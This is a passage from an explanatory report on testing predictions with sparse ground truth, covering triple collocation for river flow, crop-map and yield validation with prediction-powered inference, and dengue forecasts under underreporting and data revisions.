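Each *a* is a constant offset, each *b* is a scale factor and each *e* is a random error. If the errors are unrelated to one another and to the true flow, they have no effect on how the estimates vary together, which depends only on *T*:

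Cov(*x*, *y*) = *b*₁*b*₂ Var(*T*)

Cov(*x*, *z*) = *b*₁*b*₃ Var(*T*)

Cov(*y*, *z*) = *b*₂*b*₃ Var(*T*)

Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the third gives *b*₁² Var(*T*), the part of the variance of *x* that comes from the true flow. The rest is error:

Var(*e*₁) = Var(*x*) − Cov(*x*, *y*) Cov(*x*, *z*) ÷ Cov(*y*, *z*)

Every term on the right side of the equation can be calculated from the three data sets. If Var(*x*) is 5 and all three covariances are 4, the error variance of *x* is 5 − 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 1.

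The result depends on three assumptions: each estimate has a straight-line relationship with the true flow, its errors are unrelated to that flow, and the errors of the three estimates are unrelated to one another. A river model that is accurate for ordinary flows but underestimates large floods violates the first assumption.

Triple collocation also can't detect a constant bias. A model that always predicts half the true flow has *b* = 0.5 and no random error, so its estimated error variance is zero. The method is therefore unsuitable for checking predictions of whether a river will overtop a levee.

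### When two data sets share an error

Now suppose that *x* and *y* are river models that use the same rainfall data. When the rainfall is wrong, both models are wrong in the same direction, and this raises their covariance from 4 to 4.5. The estimated error variance of *x* falls to 5 − 4.5 × 4 ÷ 4 = 0.5, although the model is no better than before. If all three data sets have a variance of 5 and a true error variance of 1.0, the estimates are:

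| Data set | True error variance | Estimate with unrelated errors | Estimate when *x* and *y* share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| *y* | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| *z* | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.44 |

The shared error is in both *x* and *y*, so the formula counts it as part of the true flow. This makes *z* look like the least accurate of the three because it lacks that error. Averaging the data sets with weights inversely proportional to these error estimates gives *z* about 15% of the weight. The most accurate average would give it 43%, because it is the only one with independent information.

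*Evaluation of Assumptions in Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis* (2014) tested triple collocation in four heavily instrumented watersheds, using two kinds of satellite data and a land-surface model. Errors that were correlated between sources distorted the results much more than errors that depended on the true soil moisture, and the method generally underestimated the random error.

In an extreme case, one data set contains the other two. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (Vandal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used triple collocation to compare two satellite wind products with weather-balloon measurements. It left out ERA5, a widely used reanalysis, because ERA5 already incorporates balloon data and satellite winds. Including it would have made ERA5's estimated error fall towards zero.

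Sun, Tangdamrongsub and colleagues (2026) were the first to apply triple collocation to river flow worldwide, in *Assessing and optimizing high-resolution global river streamflow estimates with triple collocation analysis*. They ran three physical models for 2000 to 2022, estimated each model's errors, and used the results to weight an average of the three. All three models used weather data from ERA5 or its land version, so a storm missing from ERA5 would be missing from every model. Sun and colleagues warn that shared weather data can break the assumption of independent errors. In the worked example, a shared error that raised every covariance to 4.5 would lower every error estimate to 0.5.

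They checked the weighted average at 1,707 gauges using the Kling-Gupta efficiency, where 1 is a perfect score. On a grid of about 10 kilometres, the weighted average scored 0.50, and a plain average and the best single model each scored 0.49. On a grid of about 50 kilometres, the weighted average scored 0.49, the plain average 0.51 and the best model 0.38. Averaging helped a good deal on the coarser grid, but using triple collocation weights instead of equal weights made little difference on either grid. Related errors may be the reason, though the study didn't test this.

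For an ungauged river, the obvious three data sets are Google's model, GloFAS and SWOT. Both models use weather data from ECMWF, while SWOT doesn't depend on rainfall data. Triple collocation is therefore likely to make both models look more accurate than they are and SWOT less accurate than it is. The comparison between the two models could still be fair if they are on the same scale, because a shared error would then lower both models' error estimates by the same amount.

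### When the reference is another model

An emulator is a model that learns to reproduce another model's output. It can, for instance, give the results of a slow physical simulation in seconds. But a high score shows only that the emulator copies the other model well.

*Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (Akinrele, Halgren and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a Transformer, on simulated flows from the US National Water Model, a physical model. A Transformer compares all the time steps in a sequence with one another instead of processing them in order. The networks had to predict the flow in an upstream stretch of river one hour ahead, in 601 basins.

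With only local weather and basin attributes, both networks had a median normalised NSE of 0.56. Adding downstream weather and flow raised this to 0.93 for the LSTM and 0.90 for the Transformer. Normalised NSE is usually calculated as 1 ÷ (2 − NSE), so predicting the average flow every hour would score 0.5. By this formula, 0.56 corresponds to an NSE of only about 0.21, and 0.93 to about 0.92.

The comparison is a reasonable way to choose between networks, since both had the same task, but it is much weaker evidence about ungauged rivers. The National Water Model calculated the flows from the same weather data that the networks received, so the rainfall data always matched the flows. It also calculated the downstream flow from the upstream flow, and a network can partly learn to reverse that calculation. On a real river, farmers take water out between the two points and the gauge has errors,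 so knowing the downstream flow would probably help less.

Akinrele and colleagues also split the data by time, not by place, so even within the simulation they didn't test the networks on places withheld from training. A map in the paper labels the simulated flows "observed", so a hurried reader could easily mistake them for gauge readings. The team plans to test the networks on measured flows next.

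*Observation-Guided Neural Surrogate Learning for Scientific Simulation Emulation* (2026) describes a neural network trained on a physical simulation to map flooding and also to match measurements at one gauge. Away from that gauge, the network can still repeat the simulation's errors. The paper calls for independent checks, such as satellite images, high-water marks and field reports, before anyone claims that the maps are accurate.

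### A score of 0.90 without a gauge

*Historical hydrometric context and explainable multi-horizon evaluation of a GloFAS-derived discharge product* (Haro-Sarango, Cachay-Salcedo and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about this distinction. The researchers wanted to forecast flow near Babahoyo, a flood-prone city in Ecuador, but couldn't obtain a continuous flow record. They used daily flows from GloFAS instead, training several models to predict future GloFAS values from past ones and the weather.

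The best model, a form of linear regression, had an NSE of 0.90 one day ahead and 0.42 fourteen days ahead in the final test year. Haro-Sarango and colleagues state that these scores measure agreement with GloFAS and do not validate the model against the river. They had not confirmed that the GloFAS grid cell represents the right stretch of river.

Most of the one-day score came from GloFAS flows changing slowly. Shuffling the current GloFAS value worsened the one-day forecasts about 19 times as much as shuffling the next most important input. In an earlier test on data from 2020, the regression had an NSE of 0.78 one day ahead, while repeating the latest GloFAS value scored 0.43.

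The forecasts' error against the river's actual flow depends on the error in GloFAS. In the final year, the one-day forecasts differed from GloFAS by about 44 cubic metres per second (root mean square error). If GloFAS was wrong by 100, the forecasts could be wrong by anywhere from 56 to 144. Since nobody knows the GloFAS error near Babahoyo, the 0.90 gives no upper limit on the forecast error.

The forecasts could also drift away from GloFAS. When the team fed each one-day forecast back in to predict the next day, the predicted flow rose from 152 to 277 cubic metres per second. GloFAS's forecast for the same dates was between about 45 and 82. Haro-Sarango and colleagues call this a consistency failure. Without measurements, they couldn't say which forecast was closer to the river's actual flow. They recommend using GloFAS's forecasts unless the local model repeatedly does better.

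Old records may provide a partial check. Ecuador's meteorological and hydrological institute published yearbooks with daily water levels from a station on the same river system. The team can't convert these levels into flows without a rating curve, which it doesn't have, but it can use them to check whether GloFAS puts the high water in the right weeks. It has written a program to match the two by date. Somebody has to finish digitising the yearbooks and check the numbers by hand.

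## Checking crop maps and yield forecasts with a small local sample

A crop stays in the same field for months, so a team can check a prediction by visiting the field or studying a high-resolution satellite image. A few hundred checks can show how accurate a crop map is and correct the totals that officials take from it.

### A cropland map of Togo in ten days

In 2020, Togo's government planned to give farmers aid to boost food production during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it had no detailed map of where they farmed. Most Togolese farms are smaller than a hectare, and the existing maps were old or too coarse to show many of them. NASA Harvest, the US space agency's food security and agriculture programme, made a new map in under ten days. *Rapid Response Crop Maps in Data Sparse Regions* (Kerner, Tseng and colleagues, 2020) describes the method.

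Field visits would have taken too long, so experts labeled spots as crop or not crop from high-resolution satellite images. The team started with 631 labels in Togo, including 43 from a crowdsourced collection. They trained a model, looked for places where its map seemed unreliable, such as shorelines where plants come and go, and added 688 labels there. They also used about 36,000 crowdsourced labels from around the world.

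The model was an LSTM that processed a year of monthly images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites for each 10-metre pixel. Its last stage had two versions, one for Togo and one for everywhere else, so the network could learn from farms worldwide how crops change over a year and still adapt its final output to Togo.

To test the map, the team picked 350 random points in the country. Four experts labelled each one, the majority decided, and the team dropped the ties. This left 306 points, of which 106 were crop. In the results below, false crop points lower the precision and missed ones lower the recall:

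| Map or model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Harvest's LSTM, Togo and world labels | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| LSTM, Togo labels only | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, Togo labels only | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GFSAD, an earlier 30-metre map | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The new map was clearly better than GFSAD, but it may not have been the best choice for distributing aid. It missed about a third of the cropland, while a simple random forest missed only 12% but raised more false alarms. A farmer whose field is missing from the map may get no aid, while an official who visits a false alarm soon finds no farm there. The team preferred the LSTM's map for its accuracy and precision, and because they expected the LSTM to work better in later years.

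The scores also don't reflect how uncertain the test labels were. All four experts agreed on only 181 of the 350 points. Dropping the 44 ties removed some of the hardest points, which probably raised the scores. An accuracy of 0.83 means the map was right at about 254 of the remaining 306 points. If it was also right at half of the ties, its accuracy over all 350 would be 0.79. Three of the four experts had also drawn training labels, so the test can't detect mistakes they made in both sets.

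A set of random test labels can be reused to check maps other than the one it was made for. *Evaluating the Role of Training Data Origin for Country-Scale Cropland Mapping* (2023), a study of Nigeria, used the same 306 points to assess three global land-cover maps.

### Eleven maps that rarely agree

*How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues, 2023) compares 11 public maps in eight African countries. It uses 3,386 reference points, again labelled from satellite images, and keeps only points that all the labellers agreed on.

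The maps' average F1 score ranged from 0.21 in Mali to 0.71 in Rwanda, and individual maps scored from 0 to 0.85. In every country, fewer than 0.5% of pixels were cropland on all 11 maps, which is far less land than people farm there.

Agreement among 11 maps is a strict standard, since one bad map is enough to break it. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in definitions and dates. For example, GFSAD counts fallow land and coffee and tea plantations, while another map, GLAD, leaves out woody crops. The maps also describe different years, from 2009 to 2020. But the low F1 scores show that many of the differences are errors.

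Accuracy alone is as misleading for rare cropland as for rare floods. Only about 2% of the Malian reference points were cropland, so a map by the software company Esri that marked none of the points as crop was about 98% accurate, with an F1 of 0. The sample also contained only ten crop points, too few to learn much about Malian cropland.

Combining the maps by majority vote gave a mean F1 of 0.65 across the eight countries, the same as the best two individual maps. Voting works well when the maps' errors are independent, but one of the 11 maps was assembled from several others, including three in the comparison.

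### How many points are enough?

If *p* is the share of *n* random points that a map gets right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a map is right at 80% of 300 checked points, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16 ÷ 300), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the map's true accuracy is probably between 75% and 85%. With 30 points, the margin is about 14 percentage points, and the true accuracy could be from 66% to 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many points. The size of the country hardly affects the margin, so 300 points give about the same precision for Nigeria as for Togo.

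Scores for a single class are based on fewer points. The Togo map's recall of 0.68 comes from 106 crop points and has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The random forest's recall of 0.88 is far enough above this to show that it found more of the cropland. The difference between their F1 scores, 0.74 and 0.76, is too small to be meaningful.

The formula assumes that the points are independent, but neighbouring pixels are not. If a model gets one pixel in a maize field right, it will probably get the next one right too. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) estimates that about 140,000 test pixels in one satellite scene of Iowa contained as much information as 610 independent ones, and that about 150,000 pixels in another Iowa scene contained as much as 11,900. Three hundred points scattered over a country can therefore be nearly as informative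 as a very large block of labelled pixels, and they represent the country much better.

### When field teams choose the fields

Random points are often hard to reach, so field teams drive along roads, skip tiny plots and leave out steep or remote land. Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, measured how much this matters in five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every parcel to claim subsidies. These declarations gave the researchers the correct crop for every parcel.

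They simulated six ways of choosing 1,000 parcels to label. For each, they trained a model to tell the region's most common crop from all others and compared its cross-validation score with its true score over the region. Both scores were macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

With randomly chosen parcels, the cross-validation score differed from the true score by less than 0.01 on average. When the simulated team favoured large parcels, cross-validation overstated the true score by up to 0.20. Favouring low ground, gentle slopes or a single pilot area also caused errors of more than 0.10 in some regions, but staying near roads made almost no difference. Zaytar and colleagues chose regions where they expected large errors, so these figures are probably near the top of the range.

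Withholding whole 5-kilometre blocks barely helped in the worst cases. The score was still up to 0.18 too high, because the withheld blocks also contained mostly large parcels. Giving more weight to labels from underrepresented kinds of land, as Brenning and Suesse did for air pollution, cut the largest average error to 0.07.

The researchers then applied the weighting to a real Kenyan dataset, which a team had collected by driving with cameras on their helmets. Random cross-validation gave a macro-F1 of 0.93, block cross-validation gave 0.76, and the weighted estimate was 0.61. Roads had made little difference in Europe, but in Kenya each photograph supplied one crop label in the field and one non-crop label on the road. A model can score well on such labels by learning to tell fields from roads. Trees cover 44% of the region, but the labels included too few trees to test whether the model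 can tell fields from woodland.

The 0.61 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.82. Few of the 2,478 labels resembled the wider region, so together they provided only as much information as 20 equally weighted labels. The whole interval is still below 0.93, which shows that 0.93 is too high. A few dozen random points in the woods and hills would probably improve the estimate more than another thousand roadside photographs.

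### Correcting the area on a map

Officials often want a total, such as how many hectares of cropland a country has. Counting the pixels that the map marks as crop gives the right total only if the number wrongly marked as crop happens to equal the number of crop pixels missed.

Suppose a map marks 30% of a country as cropland. A team checks a random sample of points and finds that 70% of those mapped as crop are crop, and so are 20% of the others. The corrected share is

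0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.21 + 0.14 = 0.35

Cropland covers 35% of the country, so counting the map's crop pixels would have missed one hectare of cropland in seven. Most of the error comes from land mapped as something other than cropland. Only a fifth of that land is crop, but the land covers a large area.

Real maps can be much further off. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (Lu, Kluger and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of the forest in the world's drylands that was 40% to 47% higher than earlier estimates from maps. People made the higher estimate by examining satellite images.

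The same map can also overstate cropland in one country and understate it in a neighboring one. In the comparison by Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues, GFSAD marked 95% of the Kenyan crop points as crop (its recall), but only 47% of the points it marked as crop were crop (its precision). Dividing recall by precision gives the mapped area as a multiple of the true area, so GFSAD shows about twice as much cropland as Kenya has. In Tanzania, where its recall was 0.67 and its precision 0.89, it shows about a quarter too little. Correcting the Tanzanian total with Kenyan error rates would make it worse.

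A team could also estimate the crop area from the random points alone, since 35% of them would be crop. With 300 points, using the map reduces the margin of error from about 5.4 percentage points to 4.7. Without the map, the team would need about 390 points to get the same precision.

### Prediction-powered inference

The same idea works for yields and other quantities. Prediction-powered inference averages a model's predictions over every place, then adds the average difference between label and prediction in a random sample:

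estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ⱼ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))

Here *f*(*x*) is the prediction for a place, *N* is the number of places with predictions, *n* is the number of places in the sample, and *y* is the measured value.

Suppose a model predicts an average maize yield of 2.4 tonnes per hectare over 10,000 fields. A survey team weighs the grain from 50 of these fields, chosen at random, and finds an average of 1.9. The model had predicted 2.3 for the same 50 fields, so it was 0.4 too high in the sample, and the corrected average for the region is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0. This is slightly higher than the team's 1.9 because the 50 fields were probably a little poorer than average, given their lower predicted yield.

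The model can be badly biased without biasing the result, because the sample measures the bias and the formula removes it, but a better model makes the estimate more precise. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the model's R², so if a model explains half of the variation, about half as many labels are needed. The rule is less reliable for samples of fewer than 20.

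*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and tested it on deforestation in the Amazon. The method needed 21 labels to show that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 without the satellite predictions. The predictions alone gave a narrow interval that missed the true figure. Survey statisticians have used similar corrections since the 1970s, as Shirota (2026) notes in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*.

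Lu and colleagues applied the method to satellite maps to study how environmental variables are related. In one test, they estimated how forest cover in the United States changes with elevation, using 500 labels and map predictions for 67,968 squares about a kilometre wide. They checked the results against the true values, which they had for every square. The map alone gave a narrow confidence interval that missed the true relationship. Combining the map with the labels gave an interval that included it. Getting an interval that narrow from labels alone would have taken about 3,300 of them.

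Across the four applications, the gain ranged from 1.2 to 16.7 times. The smallest gain was in estimating the link between deforestation in Brazil and distance from a river. Based on the map alone, forest near rivers seemed significantly more likely to disappear, but with the labels included, there might be no link.

### Photographs and crop cuts

Crop insurers in Africa already collect random samples. Some policies pay every farmer in a zone when the zone's average yield is low. Insurers measure that average by taking crop cuts, which means harvesting and weighing small patches of randomly chosen fields. *Scalable Vision-Guided Crop Yield Estimation* (Li, Irgau and colleagues, 2025) tested whether photographs of additional fields could make these averages more precise. The study used crop cuts and photographs from nearly 20,000 rice and maize fields in Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

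They trained a neural network to predict yield from a photograph, then used a version of prediction-powered inference that relies less on the predictions when they are poor. In large samples, this version can't do worse than using the crop cuts alone. Adding photographs improved the estimates as much as taking 73% more crop cuts would have for Nigerian rice, 12% more for Zambian maize and 23% more for Zimbabwean maize.

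The maize gains are more trustworthy than the rice gain. Within a zone, the photographs explained only 14% to 26% of the variation in yield (the R²). With four photographed fields for every field with crop cuts, as the researchers simulated, the expected gain is about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × R²) − 1. This gives 13% for Zambia and 26% for Zimbabwe, close to the reported gains. For Nigerian rice, with an R² of 0.20, it gives 19%. The reported gain of 73% comes from just 29 zones, and Li, Irgau and colleagues report that their theoretical estimate lies within that figure's margin of error.

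The team had no extra photographs, so they created the additional fields by resampling the ones they had. An insurer would still have to choose the fields for crop cuts at random and show that the gain holds for new fields.

A ministry may want to know how much the best farms achieve, as well as the average, to see what other farms could gain from fertilizer or better seed. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used 4,173 of these maize fields, all in Zimbabwe, to estimate the yield that only the top 5% exceed. The image-based predictions alone severely underestimated this yield, probably because they lie too close to the average, as the forecasts of AI weather models do.

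### Thousands of fields in one drought

Unlike a crop map, which describes a past season, a yield forecast has to work in a future one. Testing it on random fields from the years it was trained on is therefore too easy. If a model is trained on 4,000 of 5,000 fields from a drought year, it can learn that yields were low that year and predict the other 1,000 correctly. Testers have to withhold all of a year's fields from training.

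Even a large test set may then contain very little information. Suppose a test covers 5,000 fields in one drought year, and the model's errors at any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, because the same drought affected both. The effective number of independent fields is

5,000 ÷ (1 + 4,999 × 0.5) ≈ 2

With 50,000 fields, it would still be 2. More fields give a more precise figure for how the model did in that drought, but they provide almost no evidence of how it will do in the next one, which may come at a different stage of the crop's growth. That evidence has to come from more years of data.

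A model meant for a country without yield records needs a harder test, on a country left entirely out of its training data. The training data should also exclude the test year for every other country, as Google's team did for rivers, because one drought can hit Zambia and Zimbabwe in the same year.

### Does AI beat the average?

*Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of this kind, withheld whole years. It used CY-Bench, a public collection of yield statistics, weather, soil and satellite data for more than 12,000 districts and similar regions. CY-Bench covers maize in 36 countries and wheat in 27.

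For each country, the researchers trained the models on the earlier years and predicted the next one. They then added that year to the training data and repeated the process until they had forecasts for five years. They compared these forecasts with each region's past average, its past trend, and the output of LPJmL, a physical model that simulates daily crop growth.

The table shows median results across countries. TabICL and TabDPT are neural networks pretrained on many unrelated tables, so they need fewer examples of a new task. Error is root mean square error, scaled so that countries are comparable. "Between regions" is the correlation of predicted and actual yields across a country's regions in one year, and "between years" is the correlation across years in one region.

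| Crop | Model | Error | Between regions | Between years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | Past trend | 25.4% | 0.71 | −0.27 |
| Maize | LPJmL | 34.1% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Maize | TabICL | 24.2% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Wheat | Past trend | 18.3% | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| Wheat | LPJmL | 23.5% | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Wheat | TabDPT | 15.9% | 0.83 | 0.22 |

For maize, the past trend has almost the same error as TabICL, although it contains no information about the season's weather. The trend does well because some districts have better soil or more fertilizer and produce more every year. A relief agency already knows which districts those are and needs to know whether this year will be bad, which the trend doesn't help predict. Across years, the trend's forecasts correlate negatively with actual yields, probably because a good harvest raises the next forecast but is usually followed by an ordinary year.

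The AI models contain a little information about good and bad years. A correlation of 0.33 means that the forecasts account for about 11% of the variation from year to year. Each region's correlation is also based on only five years, so it would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Having many regions helps less than it seems, because regions in the same country share much of their weather.

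Kallenberg and colleagues also compared the best AI model in each country with the best of the three traditional methods. The AI model had the lower error in 26 of 36 countries for maize and 21 of 27 for wheat, with median reductions of 8.8% and 11.9%. This comparison favours AI because they chose the best of as many as 16 AI models by their errors in the test years, whereas a ministry has to choose its model before the harvest. The single models in the table are a fairer guide and suggest a modest gain for wheat and a small one for maize.

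### Countries without yield records

Kallenberg and colleagues trained each model separately for each country on that country's own harvests, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the AI models would do in a country without yield records. Without those records, there would also be no past average or trend to compare the models against. A fair baseline there might be a rough national average, or the yields of neighbouring countries with a similar climate.

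LPJmL's correlations of 0.22 for maize and 0.34 for wheat, however, are probably close to what it would achieve without any local yields. It simulates crops from weather and soil, and the team used local yields only to rescale its output to each region's past average and variability, which hardly affects a correlation between years. LPJmL could therefore weakly indicate whether a season will be good or bad, but nobody could reliably convert that into tonnes without local records.

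An AI model trained on other countries might do better or worse than this. The area of applicability could show whether a country's climate and soil resemble those in the training data, but CY-Bench has no data on fertilizer, irrigation, seed varieties or pests. A withheld-country test could only use countries that publish district yields, and these may have better roads, markets and agricultural services than countries that don't.

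Prediction-powered inference could use yields measured in a few dozen randomly chosen fields to correct the estimate of a season's average yield. But it would take such samples from many seasons to show whether the model can predict which years will be good or bad.

### How true are the measured yields?

All of these corrections assume that the measured yield is accurate. In *Eyes in the Sky, Boots on the Ground*, Lobell, Azzari and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption by measuring yields in several ways on small maize farms in eastern Uganda in 2016.

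After the harvest, farmers told the survey team how much maize each plot had produced. Survey workers also marked out a randomly placed 8-by-8-metre square on each of 463 plots, then harvested and weighed the grain inside it. On a random selection of the plots, 211 according to a World Bank blog post, they harvested the whole plot. Researchers usually consider a full harvest the best measurement, but it takes so much labour that it is rarely practical. The team measured each plot's area by satellite positioning, so errors in area couldn't explain the differences between the methods.

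The farmers' reports were, on average, more than double the measured yields. An earlier version of the paper, *Eyes in the sky, boots on the ground*, also found that the reports explained less than 1% of the variation in yield between plots, so they were almost useless for telling good plots from bad ones. Farmers may round their figures, forget what they picked early, or count in sacks and basins of different sizes.

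The crop cuts had nearly the same average yield as the full harvests, but they explained only about a quarter of the variation between plots. A typical plot covered about 1,100 square metres, and the crop-cut square covered only 6% of that. Most farmers also grew beans, cassava or other crops among the maize, which makes one corner of a plot a poor guide to the rest. Estimates from Sentinel-2 images explained at least as much of the variation in full harvests as the crop cuts did.

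Crop cuts are therefore good labels for the average yield of many fields but poor ones for a single field. An insurer that averages 30 fields can use them because the errors largely cancel out. But if crop cuts explain a quarter of the variation in full harvests, even a model that predicted every full harvest perfectly would have an R² of only about 0.25 against them. The photographs of African fields explained 14% to 26% of the variation in crop cuts within a zone, which is a better result against a limit of about 25% than against 100%. Some of the apparent error probably comes from the labels, although the limit may be different in those countries, and Li, Irgau and colleagues averaged two cuts per field, which should raise it.

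Averaging the farmers' reports doesn't remove their upward bias. A team that corrected its model with reports from 50 random farmers would get an average yield about twice the true one, and asking 5,000 farmers would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

Lobell and colleagues write that surveys in poorer countries have traditionally relied on farmers' own reports, so some official yield statistics may contain the same exaggeration. If farmers always reported double their true yields, a forecast could still be right about which years were good. If they exaggerate more in some years than in others, the record is wrong about how the years compare, and a benchmark may give a model a lower score for a forecast that was closer to the real harvest.

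## Testing disease forecasts when the case counts are incomplete

The Ugandan farmers reported more than twice the maize they had grown. Official disease counts, by contrast, are usually too low, because a sick person is counted only after several steps and some people drop out at each one.

### From infection to reported case

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, and most infections cause mild symptoms or none. To become a reported case, an infected person has to feel ill, go to a clinic and get the right diagnosis, and the clinic has to pass it on to the health ministry. Suppose 10,000 people in a district catch dengue in one month. A quarter of them feel ill, 40% of those go to a clinic, the clinic correctly diagnoses half of these patients, and it reports 80% of its diagnoses:

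10,000 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 400

The ministry learns of one infection in 25. If it reports 400 cases, a model that predicted 400 gets a perfect score, although there were 10,000 infections.

Good laboratory testing only partly closes this gap. Hosseini, Cohnstaedt and Scoglio (2025), in *A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases*, forecast dengue in Florida, where doctors are advised to order two tests for a recent infection because together they detect more cases than either alone. The researchers consider the counts accurate but note that the counts omit infections without symptoms and unreported illnesses. Their model allows for reporting errors by adding random noise to each week's count. The noise is as likely to raise a count as lower it, so it can't represent cases that are always missing.

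Epidemiologists call the ratio of actual to reported cases an expansion factor. To measure it, they need a group of people whose health is closely monitored. *Dengue Incidence, Seroprevalence, and Expansion Factors from Active Surveillance, Brazil, 2016–2021* uses the placebo group of a vaccine trial. It divides the rate of confirmed dengue in this group by the rate in the national records for the same towns and period.

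These factors differ greatly between countries. *High Dengue Case Capture Rate in Four Years of a Cohort Study* estimates that up to 28 symptomatic infections may occur in Nicaragua for each one reported. *Symptomatic Dengue Disease in Five Southeast Asian Countries*, which uses a vaccine trial, gives a factor of 31.7 for Malaysia and 5.5 for Vietnam. The 95% interval for Malaysia runs from 17 to 58, so even the trial gives only a rough estimate. Going by the central estimates, a Malaysian official who used Vietnam's factor would miss more than four in five cases.

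Many countries have no local study from which to calculate an expansion factor, the number by which reported cases are multiplied to estimate total cases, so they have to use one from elsewhere. In *Use of Expansion Factors to Estimate the Burden of Dengue*, Undurraga, Halasa and Shepard (2013) estimated the missing factors in Southeast Asia from a statistical relationship between the quality of a country's health system and the share of cases the country reports.

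Severe cases are usually easier to count. According to *Economic Impact of Dengue Illness in the Americas*, field studies found correction factors of only 1.4 to 3.4 for patients in hospital. The record for testing a forecast of hospital cases may therefore be more reliable. However, *Epidemiology and costs of dengue in Thailand* cites a study of children in Ratchaburi province that found the opposite, with a factor of 3.3 for hospital patients and 1.0 for outpatients.

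### When the reported share changes

Underreporting does little harm if an agency only wants to know when cases will rise and the expansion factor (the number of infections per reported case) stays constant. If clinics always report one infection in 25, for example, reports double when infections double.

When the share of infections that gets reported changes, a correct forecast can look wrong. Suppose infections stay at 10,000 a month, but a new clinic opens and the reported share rises from 4% to 8%. Reports double from 400 to 800, which looks like an outbreak. A model that correctly predicted no change in infections now appears to have missed an outbreak.

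The opposite error is more dangerous. If infections double to 20,000 but the clinics run out of test kits and the reported share falls to 2%, reports stay at 400. A model that predicted 400 again would get a perfect score for a month in which infections doubled.

A tester can look for changes in reporting or testing by recalculating the counts from only the clinics that reported throughout the period, and by checking how many tests those clinics carried out. If reports doubled because a clinic opened, the count from the older clinics should have stayed about the same. This requires records from individual clinics, but public data often contain only provincial totals.

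*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 forecasting models on 40 public datasets of case counts, nine of them for dengue. The share of zeros in the dengue data ranges from 0.5% in Colombia to 37% in Panama. A zero can mean that nobody had dengue or that nobody reported it, and a forecast of zero gets the same score in both cases.

Six of the 40 collections also have gaps, which the team filled by repeating the last available count. A forecast of "no change" is then automatically right on the filled dates. The gaps are too few to matter much in this benchmark, but the same method could badly distort a test in a district whose clinic stopped reporting for three months.

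### Using the counts available on the day

Even cases that do get reported may arrive late. Epidemiologists call the later additions backfill. In this example, a forecaster is working at the end of week 4 of a growing epidemic:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final count, known months later | 200 | 240 | 290 | 350 |
| Share that has arrived by the end of week 4 | 100% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
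| Count available at the end of week 4 | 200 | 228 | 232 | 175 |

Cases have risen by about a fifth every week, but the available counts appear to show that the epidemic has peaked. Suppose the final count for week 5 is 420. A model that repeats the latest count would predict 175 and be wrong by 245. If a researcher tests the same model a year later on the final counts, it will predict 350 and be wrong by 70.

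*Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), a survey of the field, describes how to test forecasts when case counts are later revised. The tester gives the model the data as it stood on the day of each forecast, then scores the forecast against the revised counts, which are closer to the true number of cases. Using the early counts for both would reward a model for predicting the reporting delay.

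Inputs other than case counts may also be revised. *Back2Future* (2021) found substantial revisions in digital signals used to forecast COVID-19, so a tester needs old versions of those too.

Revisions also affect training. *Forecasting* (2020) discusses models that learn from mostly revised data but must start each live forecast from unrevised figures. In the example above, such a model would have learned that a fall from 232 to 175 usually means an epidemic is ending. Training it on the counts available at the time would let it learn that the latest count is nearly always too low. River models trained on reanalysis weather face the same kind of distribution shift.

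*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examines a case in which revised data favoured an AI model. Google had tested its forecasts on past US data and compared them with those of an ensemble run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC ensemble had made its forecasts in real time from the counts then available, while Google's model could use corrected counts. In Washington DC and Puerto Rico, the CDC forecasts repeatedly started from the wrong level because the latest counts were unreliable. Google's researchers had acknowledged that they ignored this difference, but the paper argues that they probably underestimated its importance.

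The paper also groups the forecasts by how much the most recent case count was later revised. This grouping is a useful check on any retrospective comparison, since an advantage that comes from revised data should be largest where the revisions were largest.

AI forecasts can do well without this advantage. The same paper describes a study in which another model, ERA, submitted forecasts to public forecasting platforms in real time and topped the leaderboard for all three diseases it covered.

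Economists can run fair retrospective tests because institutions such as the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keep old versions of economic statistics. A health ministry that overwrites its counts every week makes such tests impossible. Saving a dated copy of each weekly file would cost almost nothing, and after two or three years the copies would provide enough data for a first test.

### Carrying dengue forecasts to another country

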